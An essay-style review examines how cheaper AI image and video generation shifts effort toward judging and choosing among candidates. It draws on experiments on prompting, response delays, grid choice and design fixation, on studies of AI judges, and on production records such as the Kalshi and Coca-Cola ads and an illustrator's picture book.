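People often find out what they want by seeing what they don't want. Weitzman's rule doesn't cover searchers who learn about other boxes by opening one, but he suspected that boxes that reveal a lot about the rest should be opened earlier. For pictures, that would mean trying one example of each of several styles before making many in any one style. Adam (1999), in *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative*, showed that reservation prices remain the best rule for a large class of ways of learning.

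Looking at candidates can improve a reviewer's judgment as well as show what the options are. If looking at 11 extra candidates raised a reviewer's discernment from 0.50 to just over 0.53, that improvement alone would justify their cost, even if none of them was any good. The formula treats discernment as fixed, so it understates the value of the first few candidates to someone who starts without a clear aim.

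### Does judgment become the scarce input?

The worked example suggests that cheaper generation makes good judging slightly more valuable. At a discernment of 0.5, the value of a small improvement in discernment is proportional to m(n), which rises from 2.09 with 34 candidates to 2.21 with 45. A tenfold price cut therefore raises that value by about 5 percent.

In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) describe recent AI as a technology that lowers the cost of prediction, meaning the use of known information to fill in missing information. Judgment is the work of finding out how much each possible outcome matters. A bank's software can predict whether a card payment is fraudulent, but someone has to decide how much worse it is to approve a fraud than to refuse an honest customer. In their model, prediction and judgment each make the other more valuable as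 long as judgment isn't too difficult.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) found in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* that better prediction raises the return on some kinds of judgment and lowers it on others, which limits the claim. The 2025 paper likewise separates opportunity judgment from *payoff judgment*, the ability to tell what to do with a result. A tool doesn't necessarily make payoff judgment more valuable, because people who have the tool put in less effort of their own, and the work may succeed no more often than before.

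The 2025 model also predicts that the tool helps less skilled workers most, because it replaces skill at carrying out the work. In the version with explicit formulas, a worker with half the skill gets twice the boost for each opportunity spotted. As the tool improves, differences in opportunity judgment matter more, and the pay gap between workers can shrink and then widen again. For pictures, this implies that people who draw badly but know what to fix would gain most, and skilled draughtsmen who don't know what to fix would gain least.

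All this depends on people remaining the only good judges. The 2019 chapter assumes they will, on the ground that software had no way to work out what a person values. In an interview published as *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (Euchner and Agrawal, 2025), Agrawal still held that only people can weigh values, preferences and trade-offs. But programs already predict which of two pictures most people will prefer, which turns part of the judging into prediction, and prediction is getting cheaper.

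Hill (2026), in *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, asks what happens if machine evaluation becomes cheap too. Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI, makes quick, structured decisions, such as scoring or sorting, for other software to use. It is named after William Stanley Jevons, the economist associated with the paradox that using a resource more efficiently can increase total consumption of it. Hill hypothesises that organisations will evaluate much more when evaluation gets cheap, provided they have unmet demand for it and the surrounding costs don't dominate.

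Suppose that, in the worked example, a program judges pictures for 0.1 cents each and generating each one costs 0.4 cents. If the program's discernment matched the reviewer's 0.50, the best number of candidates would rise from 45 to about 600, and the gain after costs would rise from $18.15 to about $28. At a discernment of 0.30, the best number would still be about 375, but the gain would be only about $16, less than the reviewer achieves alone. The program does better than the reviewer only if its discernment is above about 0.34. How well real programs judge pictures therefore matters more than any further fall in the price of generating them.

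Adding more programs helps less when their errors overlap. Hill cites a test by Kohli in which nine leading language models, used as judges, gave only about as much information as two independent ones, because they made the same mistakes. If nine programs with a discernment of 0.30 each made independent errors, the average of their scores would have a discernment of 0.69, compared with 0.41 for two. Kohli's test was about the meaning of sentences, so the ratio for pictures may differ.

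Hill also distinguishes evaluation, which checks something against a criterion, from *judgement*, which decides which criteria matter, and *authorisation*, which commits the organisation to the result. A program could rank 600 posters by how much passers-by will like them without anyone having asked whether the client wants to be liked or remembered. A program can also create work for people. If it passed one in 20 of the 600 to a person, that person would look at 30, almost as many as the 34 in the example before generation became cheap.

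Agrawal et al. and Hill both separate the choice of aims from the work that software makes cheap, so they disagree less than they seem to. Agrawal et al. expect people to keep making that choice, while Hill allows that automated systems may come to set some criteria. The reviewer in the example spends most of their time sorting and ranking. If programs can do that well, "judgment" in the sense of a quick eye for the best of 34 pictures would lose value, as would the skill of making them. Knowing what the picture is for would keep its value as long as people still choose the aims.

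Discernment may also depend on practice that cheap generation removes. In *Writing Is Not Thinking*, Fourie argues that cheap drafting lets an author test more versions of an argument, but that handing over the first attempt to put a problem into words can leave "a better text and a weaker judge". His argument is theoretical and concerns academic writing. If it also applies to images, a designer who stops sketching could benefit from extra candidates now but become worse at choosing among them within a few years.

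## Experiments on repeated prompting, waiting and choosing

The formula for the best of several pictures treats their average quality as fixed, but people rewrite their prompts between attempts. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) measured how much that rewriting improves the pictures.

### Ten attempts at copying a picture

In December 2023, the researchers recruited 2,059 people through Prolific, a website for finding paid study participants, and analysed the results of the 1,893 who did the task properly. Each person saw one of 15 pictures, such as a marketing image or a photograph of a building, and had up to 25 minutes to reproduce it with an image generator, writing at least ten prompts. Participants earned $4, plus $8 if their best picture was among the 20 percent closest to the original.

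The experiment randomly assigned participants to DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with the language model GPT-4 rewriting each prompt first. Participants did not know about the rewriting. The generators did not use earlier prompts, so participants could improve their images only by writing a better prompt.

The researchers used CLIP, a neural network that converts pictures to lists of numbers, to score how closely each result matched the target. They made ten pictures from every prompt and averaged the scores, which removes most of the effect of chance.

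People with DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher than people with DALL-E 2, or about 0.19 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random prompt from the DALL-E 3 group would score higher than one from the DALL-E 2 group about 55 percent of the time. The DALL-E 3 group also wrote prompts that were 24 percent longer and more often refined an earlier prompt instead of starting again.

To find out how much of the gain came from the model, the researchers ran each group's prompts on the other group's generator.

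| Prompts | Generator | Gain over DALL-E 2 prompts on DALL-E 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Written for DALL-E 2 | DALL-E 3 | 0.0084 |
| Written for DALL-E 3 | DALL-E 3 | 0.0164 |
| Written for DALL-E 3 | DALL-E 2 | 0.0020 (could be chance) |
| Rewritten by GPT-4 | DALL-E 3 | 0.0069 |

The better model alone accounts for 51 percent of the gain, and the changed prompts for nearly all the rest. They helped only on DALL-E 3, probably because DALL-E 2 could not follow the extra detail.

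Automatic prompt rewriting removed 58 percent of the gain. GPT-4 often added details that nobody had asked for, which hurts when the aim is an exact copy. The added details might do less harm to someone who has no particular picture in mind.

Weaker performers gained more from the better model. If skill is measured from 0 to 100, the fitted line implies a gain of about 0.022 for the weakest and 0.011 for the strongest. The paper calls the skill measure a decile, but only the 0-to-100 scale is consistent with the average gain.

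### Does a better model lead to more attempts?

Jahani and colleagues also offer a small theory of how much effort people put into prompting:

quality = 1 − e^(−θsx)

Here θ is the model's capability, s is the user's skill and x is effort. Perfect quality is 1, and each unit of effort costs k. A user who weighs quality against cost stops at a quality of 1 − k ÷ (θs). The table shows what happens when k falls or θ rises, starting from θs = 1 and k = 0.1.

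| | Best amount of effort | Quality reached | Total cost of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2.3 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| Each unit of effort costs half as much | 3.0 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| The model is twice as capable | 1.5 | 0.95 | 0.15 |

Lowering the cost of effort and improving the model raise quality by the same amount, but the first leads people to try harder and the second lets them stop sooner. The paper says a more capable model always leads people to put in more effort, but under its own formula that is true only while the quality reached is below about 0.63. The experiment can't settle this because everyone had to submit ten prompts.

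The even split between model and prompts also comes from a single upgrade between two old models. Newer generators plan before drawing, which could make the user's wording matter less or could cause the same trouble as GPT-4's rewriting.

### Later experiments with image tools

*POET* (2025) tested a program that finds what a generator's pictures have in common and varies it. The 28 users, working on four kinds of creative task, found the results more diverse and were satisfied after fewer prompts. This fits the draws model, in which more variety among candidates can make up for having fewer of them.

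*Generative AI–Assisted Workflows in Architectural Conceptual Design* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared image generation with architects' earlier practice of browsing existing buildings. In spring 2024, 36 students at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, most of them not architects, sketched a concept for a laboratory building without help. Half then revised their sketches using DALL-E 3 inside ChatGPT, and half revised theirs using ArchDaily, a website of completed buildings. Eight judges rated both versions, and the researchers compared how much each group's ratings changed.

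They found no significant overall difference between the AI and ArchDaily groups in design quality, mental workload or confidence about the task. Students' general confidence in their own creativity fell in the AI group relative to the ArchDaily group. Novices did better with AI than with ArchDaily (p = 0.046), but the researchers advise caution because the subgroups were small and the judges often disagreed.

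The lack of an overall difference is weak evidence that the two methods are equally good. With 18 people in each group, a simple comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were nearly a full standard deviation. Detecting an effect of 0.19 standard deviations, the size of the gain from DALL-E 3, would take more than 400 people in each group.

Many people learn image tools by trial and error. *How Creatives Approach GenAI Image Generation* (Liu, Kwan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 159 artists and hobbyists, whose favourite way to learn was online tutorials, closely followed by experimenting on their own. In a follow-up with 17 people, many still preferred to experiment even when they found the researchers' guidance helpful. One man who made posters for his coffee shop described his method as "all try and fail", but he preferred it to hiring someone. Cheaper generation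 makes learning this way less expensive.

### Do shorter waits produce better work?

In a 1982 report for IBM, Doherty and Thadhani argued that waiting up to two seconds for a computer to respond slowed people's thinking. Their main evidence was a record of how many commands programmers completed in an hour. Computer designers had once thought such waits did no harm, because the user was busy thinking about the next step.

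| | 3-second response | 0.3-second response |
|---|---|---|
| Commands per hour | 180 | 371 |
| Time per command | 20.0 seconds | 9.7 seconds |
| Computer's part | 3.0 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| User's part | 17.0 seconds | 9.4 seconds |

The computer became 2.7 seconds faster, and the user became 7.6 seconds faster. The report's explanation is that people hold a sequence of steps in short-term memory and have to reconstruct it after an interruption.

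A count of commands does not measure the quality of the work. Barber and Lucas (1983), in *System Response Time, Operator Productivity and Job Satisfaction*, proposed subtracting errors from the count, since someone who works faster may also make more mistakes.

IBM also reported evidence on finished work. Engineers at one laboratory took 23.5 minutes instead of 36 to wire a circuit card when the computer's response time fell from 0.6 to 0.25 seconds. In Portsmouth, England, a programming team with a response time of 0.84 seconds instead of the usual 2.3 finished a project with 39 percent less labour than managers had estimated. Testers found 3.0 faults per hundred units of program, compared with 6.9 in the team's previous project. The team reportedly explored more solutions than usual, and its results are the best argument that faster tools can improve quality.

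But the Portsmouth programmers also got their own terminals, and the comparison was between different projects. IBM had a commercial interest in the result because it sold the computers that made fast responses possible. The report also overstates one gain. Five clerks who forecast demand for parts went from 99 to 336 commands an hour, a rise of 239 percent, not the 339 percent printed in the report.

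A different result comes from the National Institutes of Health, the American medical research agency. When its computer became overloaded and the average response slowed to four seconds, the average session grew from 32 minutes to 48. People still used about 90 commands per session, so the slowdown made the job longer without changing how many attempts they made. Each command took almost 11 seconds longer, far more than the delay itself.

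Liu and Heer (2014), in *The Effects of Interactive Latency on Exploratory Visual Analysis*, ran a controlled experiment on open-ended work. Sixteen people with data analysis experience explored two large datasets, one of domestic flights and one of users' visits to places, spending up to 30 minutes on each and speaking their thoughts aloud. The researchers did not tell participants that the software added half a second to each operation for one of the datasets.

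With the delay, people did less, looked at less of the data, and made observations and hypotheses less often. People who used the slow version first also did worse when they switched to the fast one. This suggests that waiting changes how people explore, and that the effect can continue after the delay is removed. In a small pilot, adding a full second of delay had made the software unusable.

Shorter delays do not always help, though. Liu and Heer describe experiments by O'Hara and Payne in which people solving a sliding-tile puzzle planned more and needed fewer moves when each move took more effort. Players of Warcraft III, a strategy game, did about as well with delays of several seconds, probably because planning a battle takes much longer. A designer who waits 20 seconds for a picture may use the time to think about what is wrong with the last one.

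Image generation is still slower than anything in these experiments. Cutting the wait from 22 seconds to six would let someone who spends 30 seconds on each result complete 100 rounds an hour instead of 69. It is an open question whether they would also think faster, as IBM's programmers did.

In *Towards Sustainable Creativity Support*, Paludan, Fredsgård and colleagues (2025) studied an image generator with the aim of saving energy, not measuring the effect of waiting. Their 24 participants' ratings of the tool's support for creativity differed between conditions when counted per prompt, but not per task. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to the number of pictures each prompt produced. More pictures thus made each prompt more useful without clearly improving the session as a whole.

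They also point out that a half-finished picture already shows its subject, composition and colours. A user could reject a bad one early, which would shorten the wait without faster computing. In one data-exploration experiment, people did as well with charts that filled in gradually as with instant ones, and worse when they had to wait for the finished chart.

### Choosing from a grid

In *Central Tendency Bias in Human Selection of AI-Generated Design Variations*, Chen and Jiao (2026) asked whether seeing several designs at once pushes people to choose one near the middle of the range. The idea comes from vision research, which has found that people quickly form an impression of the average of a group of objects.

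The posters in the experiment were made by hand, despite the paper's title, because the output of image generators is hard to control. For each of eight themes, the researchers arranged designs on a scale from sparse (−3) to busy (+3) and made two sets of eight posters. The high-variance set covered the whole scale, while the low-variance set stayed between −1 and +1. Fifty people aged 18 to 35 saw each set in a grid and picked the poster they liked most. In a separate round, they picked the one that best represented the set.

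| Question | Central posters chosen, high-variance sets | Central posters chosen, low-variance sets |
|---|---|---|
| Which do you like most? | 56% | 34% |
| Which best represents the set? | 66% | 38% |

Random picking would select a central poster 25 percent of the time, since the researchers counted two posters in each set as central. On the first question, the average difference between a person's two rates was about half the standard deviation of those differences. People who chose central posters and people who chose others gave much the same reasons, such as that the poster was more attractive.

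Chen and Jiao acknowledge that people may avoid extremes, or prefer whatever looks like a compromise, without forming any impression of the average. The sparsest and busiest designs may also have been worse posters. The two posters Chen and Jiao counted appeared in both kinds of set, but the alternatives in the high-variance sets included those extreme designs. If the extremes were worse, choosing the middle was good judgement, not bias. An independent rating of each poster's quality would have helped to distinguish good judgement from bias.

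The counting method also makes the comparison harder to interpret. Four of the eight posters in each low-variance set were at the centre of the scale, but the count included only two of them. If people chose the other two just as often, the share for the low-variance sets would be 68 percent, higher than the 56 percent for the varied sets. Relative to chance, the pull towards the middle would still be stronger in the varied sets, because random picking would give 25 percent there and 50 percent in the low-variance sets.

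If the bias is real, it reduces the value of making varied candidates, since an exceptional picture is more likely to be one of the unusual ones in a set. Chen and Jiao suggest showing pictures a few at a time or enlarging the unusual ones, but did not test either idea.

The choice can also narrow before anyone sees a grid of images. *Design fixation* means sticking too closely to an idea one has already seen. Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues asked 60 people with some visual design experience to sketch as many ideas as they could for a chatbot's avatar in 20 minutes (*The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*, 2024). Everyone first saw an example with 14 distinctive features. Twenty worked without help, 20 could search Google Images, and 20 could use Midjourney V4, the current version when the experiment ran in May 2023.

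| Compared with no help | Google Images | Midjourney |
|---|---|---|
| Features copied from the example, per sketch (3.3 with no help) | 4.6 | 4.9 |
| Number of sketches | 39% fewer | 19% fewer |
| Probability that the tool reduced the number of sketches | 98% | 76% |

The figures for copied features and numbers of sketches are estimates for a typical participant from the fitted statistical models. The evidence for more copying is strong, but the evidence that Midjourney led to fewer ideas is much weaker than the paper's abstract suggests, because the data are also compatible with a 30 percent increase in ideas. Variety probably fell too, and originality fell slightly. Among participants who worked without help, about 14 percent of the others had drawn the same type of avatar as a given sketch, compared with 17 percent in the Midjourney group.

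Image search caused almost as much copying as Midjourney, so much of the effect may come from looking at finished pictures of any kind. In interviews, some people said they became attached to Midjourney's pictures instead of the original example. Someone choosing among cheap candidates risks letting the first decent picture shape every later prompt.

How people see their role may also matter. *What We Risk Losing When Creating Gets Easy* (Saharan, Saharan and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by McGuire and colleagues in which people were less creative when they revised an AI draft than when they wrote their own. The difference disappeared when the task treated them as co-creators instead of editors.

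### Can programs do the choosing?

In the last section's worked example, a program that judged pictures almost for free did better than the human reviewer if its discernment was above about 0.34. That number is easier to check against experiments as a share of correct choices. If quality and scores both follow a bell curve, then for two random pictures

chance of picking the better one = 1/2 + arcsin(discernment) ÷ π

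This gives 61 percent for a discernment of 0.34 and 67 percent for the reviewer's 0.50.

Addis, Attanasi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating creative work with artificial intelligence*, compared ChatGPT 5.2 with four human judges on works from an earlier experiment in Strasbourg. In that experiment, professionals from the creative industries had 15 minutes to draw a picture that included three triangles, three squares and three circles, find an inventive way to get from 27 to 6, or write a story with ten given words. The sample had ten works from each task, and ChatGPT scored every work from 1 to 10 in 20 separate sessions.

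| | Drawings | Number puzzles | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency among the four people | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Consistency among ChatGPT's 20 sessions | 0.996 | 0.977 | 0.999 |
| Rank correlation between ChatGPT and the people | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Where the people ranked ChatGPT's favourite | 1st | 2nd | 4th |

The consistency figures are Cronbach's alpha, which is 1 when judges agree perfectly. ChatGPT was most consistent with itself on stories, where it often disagreed with people, so asking the same model to judge again adds almost nothing. Its scores were also higher than people's and less spread out. Some disagreements were large. The number puzzle that people ranked last came third in ChatGPT's ranking, and a story that people scored 7 out of 10 got only a 4 from ChatGPT.

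The correlation for drawings is high, but with ten works the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.97. Ten drawings by ten people also differ more from each other than ten pictures from one prompt, which makes them easier to rank.

Other results give less reason to rely on automatic judges. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which tested language models on marketing ideas, reports that three ways of using models as judges agreed only weakly and inconsistently with human rankings. According to PsyPost's *Humans still beat AI at one key creative task, new study finds*, an automatic scorer rated ideas that people had developed with ChatGPT above those from pairs of people, while human judges rated them below. The scorer gave longer answers higher scores, and ChatGPT's advantage disappeared once the researchers allowed for length. A program that judges pictures could similarly give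 higher scores for detail or polish.

One response is to ask several models and take a vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine language models from seven families. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items already had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct. Kohli measured how often two models made mistakes on the same items and applied a formula from survey statistics:

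independent votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation of errors)

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes (9 ÷ 4.13). Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that number above 2.6.

The nine models' combined vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model. Independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94 percent. On two other sets of sentences, the vote did worse than the best single model, by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9 percent of the time. Kohli tried more sophisticated ways of combining the votes, but these closed at most 11 percent of the gap. A test in which the models chose the better of two answers, which is closer to choosing between pictures, gave the equivalent of 2.0 independent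 votes.

Combining the votes of several AI judges can still help. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judges, made by pairing several models with different instructions, to check product labels in online shops. The judges were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but their combined vote outperformed each individual judge. Errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same family of models and at 0.34 between families. It is therefore better to get a second opinion from a different company's model than by rewording the question.

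All these judges were general-purpose language models, mostly judging text. Programs trained on people's choices between pictures, such as those used in training fast image generators, do a job closer to the reviewer's. By the formula above, such a program passes the test if it picks the picture that people prefer in more than about 61 percent of new pairs. Passing would not make it a good judge of a whole set, because a program that scores one picture at a time can miss near-copies.

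### Short tasks and professional work

| Experiment | Participants | Length | How the researchers measured success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jahani and colleagues | 1,893 online volunteers | 22 minutes (median) | Similarity to a given picture |
| Xiao and colleagues | 36 students | One design session after a tutorial | Ratings by eight judges |
| Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues | 60 people, including many students | 20 minutes | Copying, number, variety and originality of sketches |
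| Liu and Heer | 16 data analysts | Up to 30 minutes per set of data | Activity and spoken findings |
| Chen and Jiao | 50 people from university mailing lists | 32 choices | Share of central posters chosen |

None of these experiments involved a client. In Jahani and colleagues' task, people could see exactly what they were aiming for, so they could easily judge an attempt, and the only difficulty was writing the prompt. Professional briefs are often vague, and the client may change them after seeing the first pictures. Chen and Jiao asked people which poster they liked, but a designer has to predict what somebody else will accept. Professionals can also edit a nearly good picture by hand or decide that the job needs a photographer, which the participants could not do.

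The experiments fixed the number of attempts or the time, so they show little about when people choose to stop. That choice determines whether cheap generation saves money or leads people to generate so much more that the savings disappear. A participant paid for a 20-minute session has no reason to stop early, unlike a freelancer with other jobs waiting.

Professionals may respond differently from students to the same tool. Battle (2017), a doctoral thesis on software for exploring data, found that delays affected people more when they already knew the subject. If that holds for pictures, experiments with students would underestimate how much an experienced designer gains from a faster generator. Chen and Jiao report that design training did not change how varied people found the sets, but they do not report whether it changed which posters people chose.

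Skill also develops over much longer periods than an experiment lasts. Saharan and colleagues argue that designers build judgement slowly, through the resistance they meet in making things, and that generators produce pictures with most of the small decisions already made. Their position paper presents no new data, and it includes the counterargument that struggling with a prompt can also force people to work out what they want. Testing the two views would mean following designers who sketch and designers who have stopped for years, then measuring how well each group judges pictures.

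## Production records: how many outputs are made for each one used

Participants in these experiments had to make a set number of attempts or work for a set time. In production, people decide when to stop, and a few have published how many pictures or clips they made and how many they kept.

### The Kalshi advertisement

On June 11, 2025, a 30-second commercial for Kalshi, which runs a market where people bet on real events, appeared in YouTube TV's stream of an NBA Finals game. P.J. Accetturo, a director with more than 15 years' experience, made it in two days with Google's Veo 3. According to NPR's *An AI video ad is making a splash*, he needed 300 to 400 generations to get 15 usable clips.

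Accetturo kept 3.75 to 5 percent of the generated clips, or about one in every 20 to 27. If each clip ran eight seconds, Accetturo generated 40 to 53 minutes of footage for 30 seconds of advertising.

Accetturo described his method in *I can't believe Disney allowed us to run this AI ad*, an issue of his newsletter. He wrote a rough script, had a language model turn it into detailed prompts, and ran three prompts at once in separate windows. Each clip took three or four minutes. He then dictated changes to each prompt in turn, and by the time he had finished the third, the new version of the first clip was usually ready. Three windows can produce 45 to 60 clips an hour, so 300 to 400 clips would take roughly five to nine hours.

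Kalshi's spokesman, Jack Such, told NPR that the prompting cost under $2,000, but he would not disclose Accetturo's fee. In place of that fee, the calculations below use two eight-hour days at $60 an hour, the reviewer's wage in the earlier worked example. An experienced director probably charges much more.

| Cost per usable clip | At the reported cost | At 20 cents per generation |
|---|---|---|
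| Generation | up to $133 | $4 to $5 |
| Accetturo's time | $64 | $64 |

The second column uses the price that Accetturo gave for Veo 3's fast mode just after he finished the advertisement. At the reported cost, generation may have been a larger expense than his time. At 20 cents, his time would account for more than 90 percent of the total cost, as it already does for still pictures.

Accetturo also claimed a 95 percent saving compared with traditional advertising, without saying which advertisements he meant. He said the commercials that ran beside his cost more than $400,000 each. Five percent of $400,000 is $20,000, ten times the prompting bill, so he was either including his fee or comparing his work with a much cheaper kind of commercial. In the same newsletter, he recruited freelancers for the studio he was about to launch, so he had reason to make the method look cheap and his own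 skill look necessary.

Some of the 15 clips counted as "usable" may not have been broadcast. Accetturo's newsletter includes a shot he made for Kalshi that was not approved for television. If the 15 include rejected shots like that one, the true keep rate is lower.

### Coca-Cola's holiday advertisements

Coca-Cola used AI to remake its 1995 "Holidays Are Coming" commercial in 2024 and again in 2025. The 2024 figures come from Silverside AI, one of three studios that each made a version, and appear in Tom's Guide's *Coca-Cola turns to AI for its Christmas ad in 2025*. Most of the 2025 figures come from Coca-Cola's making-of video, described in TheWrap's *How Coca-Cola Made Its AI Christmas Ad* (2025).

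| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported count | 10,000 frames and 5,000 video segments | More than 70,000 video clips |
| Time with AI | Two months | About a month |
| Claimed time without AI | A year | A year |
| Clips in the finished films | Not published | Not published |

The two counts probably measure different things, so the apparent 14-fold rise in clips in a year, while the models improved, may not be an example of rebound. Silverside did not specify whether its 5,000 segments were everything it generated or only what it kept and worked on. A studio that generated 50,000 clips and edited 5,000 could truthfully have given the same number.

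The scope of the 70,000-clip figure is also uncertain. The Wall Street Journal attributed the clips to one studio's film, whereas The Decoder's *Coca-Cola once again turns to AI* attributed them to the whole campaign, which two studios worked on. Accounts differ too on what was done with the clips. TheWrap reported that specialists sorted through them, while The Decoder reported that artists refined and polished them, which would be a far larger job.

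Nobody can calculate a keep rate for either year without the number of clips used, but the 2025 rate must have been very low if all 70,000 clips were candidates. A one-minute film with a new shot every two seconds would use 30 clips, fewer than one in every 2,300 generated. Even if all versions of the campaign together used 300 different clips, the keep rate would be about 0.4 percent, roughly a tenth of Kalshi's.

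Five AI specialists handled the clips over 30 days. If they worked eight hours every day, they had about one minute per clip, including the time to write prompts. They could therefore give most clips only a quick look, unless software rejected some first.

The five specialists were only part of the staff. About 100 people worked on the 2025 campaign, according to The Wall Street Journal, as many as on earlier campaigns made without AI. Coca-Cola's chief marketing officer, Manolo Arroyo, said production was faster and cheaper, The Decoder reported, but he gave a figure only for the time. If 100 people worked for one month instead of twelve, the hours of labour would also have fallen sharply, but Coca-Cola has not published them, and probably few of the 100 worked on the film full time in either case.

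There is no count for 2026. *Coca-Cola pivots from divisive AI-generated ads for holiday campaign* (Kelly, 2026) describes new "Enjoy Joy" commercials of family and friends and links the move away from AI to the backlash against the earlier films. *Coca-Cola renuncia a la IA en su anuncio de Navidad* (2026), in the Spanish trade publication Reason Why, also reports that the company gave up AI for this year's Christmas advertisement. Coca-Cola's own announcement, *It’s Beginning to Look a Lot Like Coca‑Cola* (2026), covers the American campaign in detail but gives no production figures and no reason for the change.

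Coca-Cola has kept using the technology, and its Fanta brand ran an AI-made Halloween advertisement in October 2026. Foley (2026) panned it in *Fanta's AI slop Halloween advert is a real horror show*. Coca-Cola's holiday campaign shows that a company can generate tens of thousands of candidates, choose among them and still produce an advertisement many viewers dislike. The formula for cost per usable image does not account for viewers' reactions, because it counts a clip as usable once the maker accepts it.

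### A picture book in 320 hours

*Beyond Generation* (Kawa, 2026) gives the most detailed record of working time. Kawa, a picture-book illustrator who teaches at Shizuoka University of Art and Culture in Japan, compared two of their own books, each with 15 illustrations. Kawa drew *Carpe Diem* by hand in 2020 and made *Golden Drops Opening the Sky* in 2026 with Midjourney v6 and other AI tools.

| Hours | *Carpe Diem* (2020) | *Golden Drops* (2026) |
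|---|---|---|
| Main illustration | 1,203.6 | 1.2 |
| Completion (retouching and correction by hand) | 603.3 | 235.3 |
| Everything else | 355.9 | 83.9 |
| Total | 2,162.8 | 320.4 |
| Completion as a share of the total | 28% | 73% |

Total time fell by 85 percent. Completion took 368 fewer hours than before, although Kawa describes the saved time as reinvested in judgment and completion. Completion's share of the total rose only because drawing almost disappeared. This is the shift towards selection and finishing that the theory predicts, but the record shows no increase in the hours spent on either. Kawa gives no separate figure for choosing among candidates and does not say how many pictures Midjourney produced, so the share that was kept is unknown.

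The conventional figure is the time Kawa spent on a different book six years earlier, added up from production notes and task logs, rather than an estimate of how long *Golden Drops* would have taken by hand. Differences in the story, the amount of detail or Kawa's experience could explain some of the sevenfold gap, but hardly all of it.

For both books, Kawa counted only direct work and left out breaks and time spent thinking away from the task. This may understate the time spent on the AI book more than on the other, because an illustrator who mostly decides which picture suits a scene probably does more of the work away from the desk than one who mostly paints.

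The total also excludes the time Kawa took to build the software that sent batches of slightly varied prompts to Midjourney in the background. That work would have cancelled the time saved on a single book only if it took more than 1,842 hours. The time spent on the roughly 200 earlier artworks that Kawa used as style references is harder to ignore. If each took 80 hours, as an illustration in *Carpe Diem* did, they represent about 16,000 hours of drawing. An illustrator starting out would have no such collection to use.

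In Kawa's breakdown of the completion work, matching the style across pages took 72 hours and repairing the continuity of the story took 61, together more than half of the total. Removing faults and harmonizing texture took only 12 hours. A model that keeps characters and settings consistent from page to page could therefore save much more time than one that makes cleaner single pictures.

Kawa, an expert who designed the process, predicted before starting that its largest part, completion, would take 500 hours, more than twice the actual time. The study covers one illustrator, and no independent readers compared the quality of the two books.

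### Logs of ordinary users

Midjourney's early users typed their prompts in public channels on the chat service Discord, so researchers could count attempts without relying on anyone's memory. In *Human Learning by Model Feedback*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2023) collected prompts from one newcomer channel between January 23 and March 1, 2023. Removing prompts that included reference pictures or were not in English left 169,620 prompts from 30,394 people.

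They grouped the prompts into *threads*, each a series of attempts at the same scene. A prompt stayed in the same thread as the previous one if either contained the other, or if the two shared more than 30 percent of their combined words. The average thread had 1.58 prompts, and only 0.6 percent had ten or more.

A user who liked one of the four pictures from a prompt could ask for a larger version. Users did so for 25 percent of prompts. Counting one enlarged picture for each of those prompts gives a keep rate of about 6 percent:

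1 ÷ (4 × 4) = 1 picture in 16

This figure is rough because users could enlarge several pictures from one grid, or enlarge one because it was funny or to record their progress. Enlarging a picture doesn't show that anyone used it, and many threads probably ended because the person was only playing.

Most threads had only one or two prompts. In the 645 threads with at least ten, prompts generally grew longer and used more stock phrases such as "highly detailed", which add little information. Long prompts tended to get shorter and short ones longer, until both reached a similar length. Don-Yehiya and colleagues concluded that people were adding details they had left out and learning the style of language the model handles best.

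Other records give very different numbers of attempts, mostly because they count different things:

| Record | Counted over | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, Midjourney, 2022 | One session | About 10 prompts (median 4) |
| Xie and colleagues, Stable Diffusion, 2022 | One session | 13.7 prompts (median 5) |
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues, Midjourney, 2023 | One scene | 1.58 prompts |
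| Architecture study, 2023 | One idea | 8.4 prompts |
| Prompt elicitation study, 2026 | One participant | 5.7 requests |

The first two rows come from *A Prompt Log Analysis of Text-to-Image Generation Systems* (Xie, Pan and colleagues, 2023), which treats a 30-minute gap as the end of a session. One session can include several unrelated pictures, so the averages are not attempts per picture. The medians are less than half the averages, which means a few people wrote very many prompts.

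The architecture figure comes from *Using Text-to-Image Generation for Architectural Design Ideation* (2023), in which 15 people wrote 588 prompts while working on a cultural centre. They wrote as many as 24 prompts in a row on one idea. People with a design task made about five times as many attempts per idea as the newcomers on Discord, although the researchers in the two studies used different criteria to separate one idea from the next.

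In *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), a program showed people pictures and asked them to choose between answers before generating anything new. The 64 participants made 367 generation requests. Most answered several questions in a row early on and requested images later. These questions can replace some failed attempts, because the choices help people find out what they want.

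More attempts do not always produce more variety. According to *Exploring Language Patterns of Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025), people's prompts became more alike as they took part more. Similar prompts, like repeated ones, make each extra candidate less useful.

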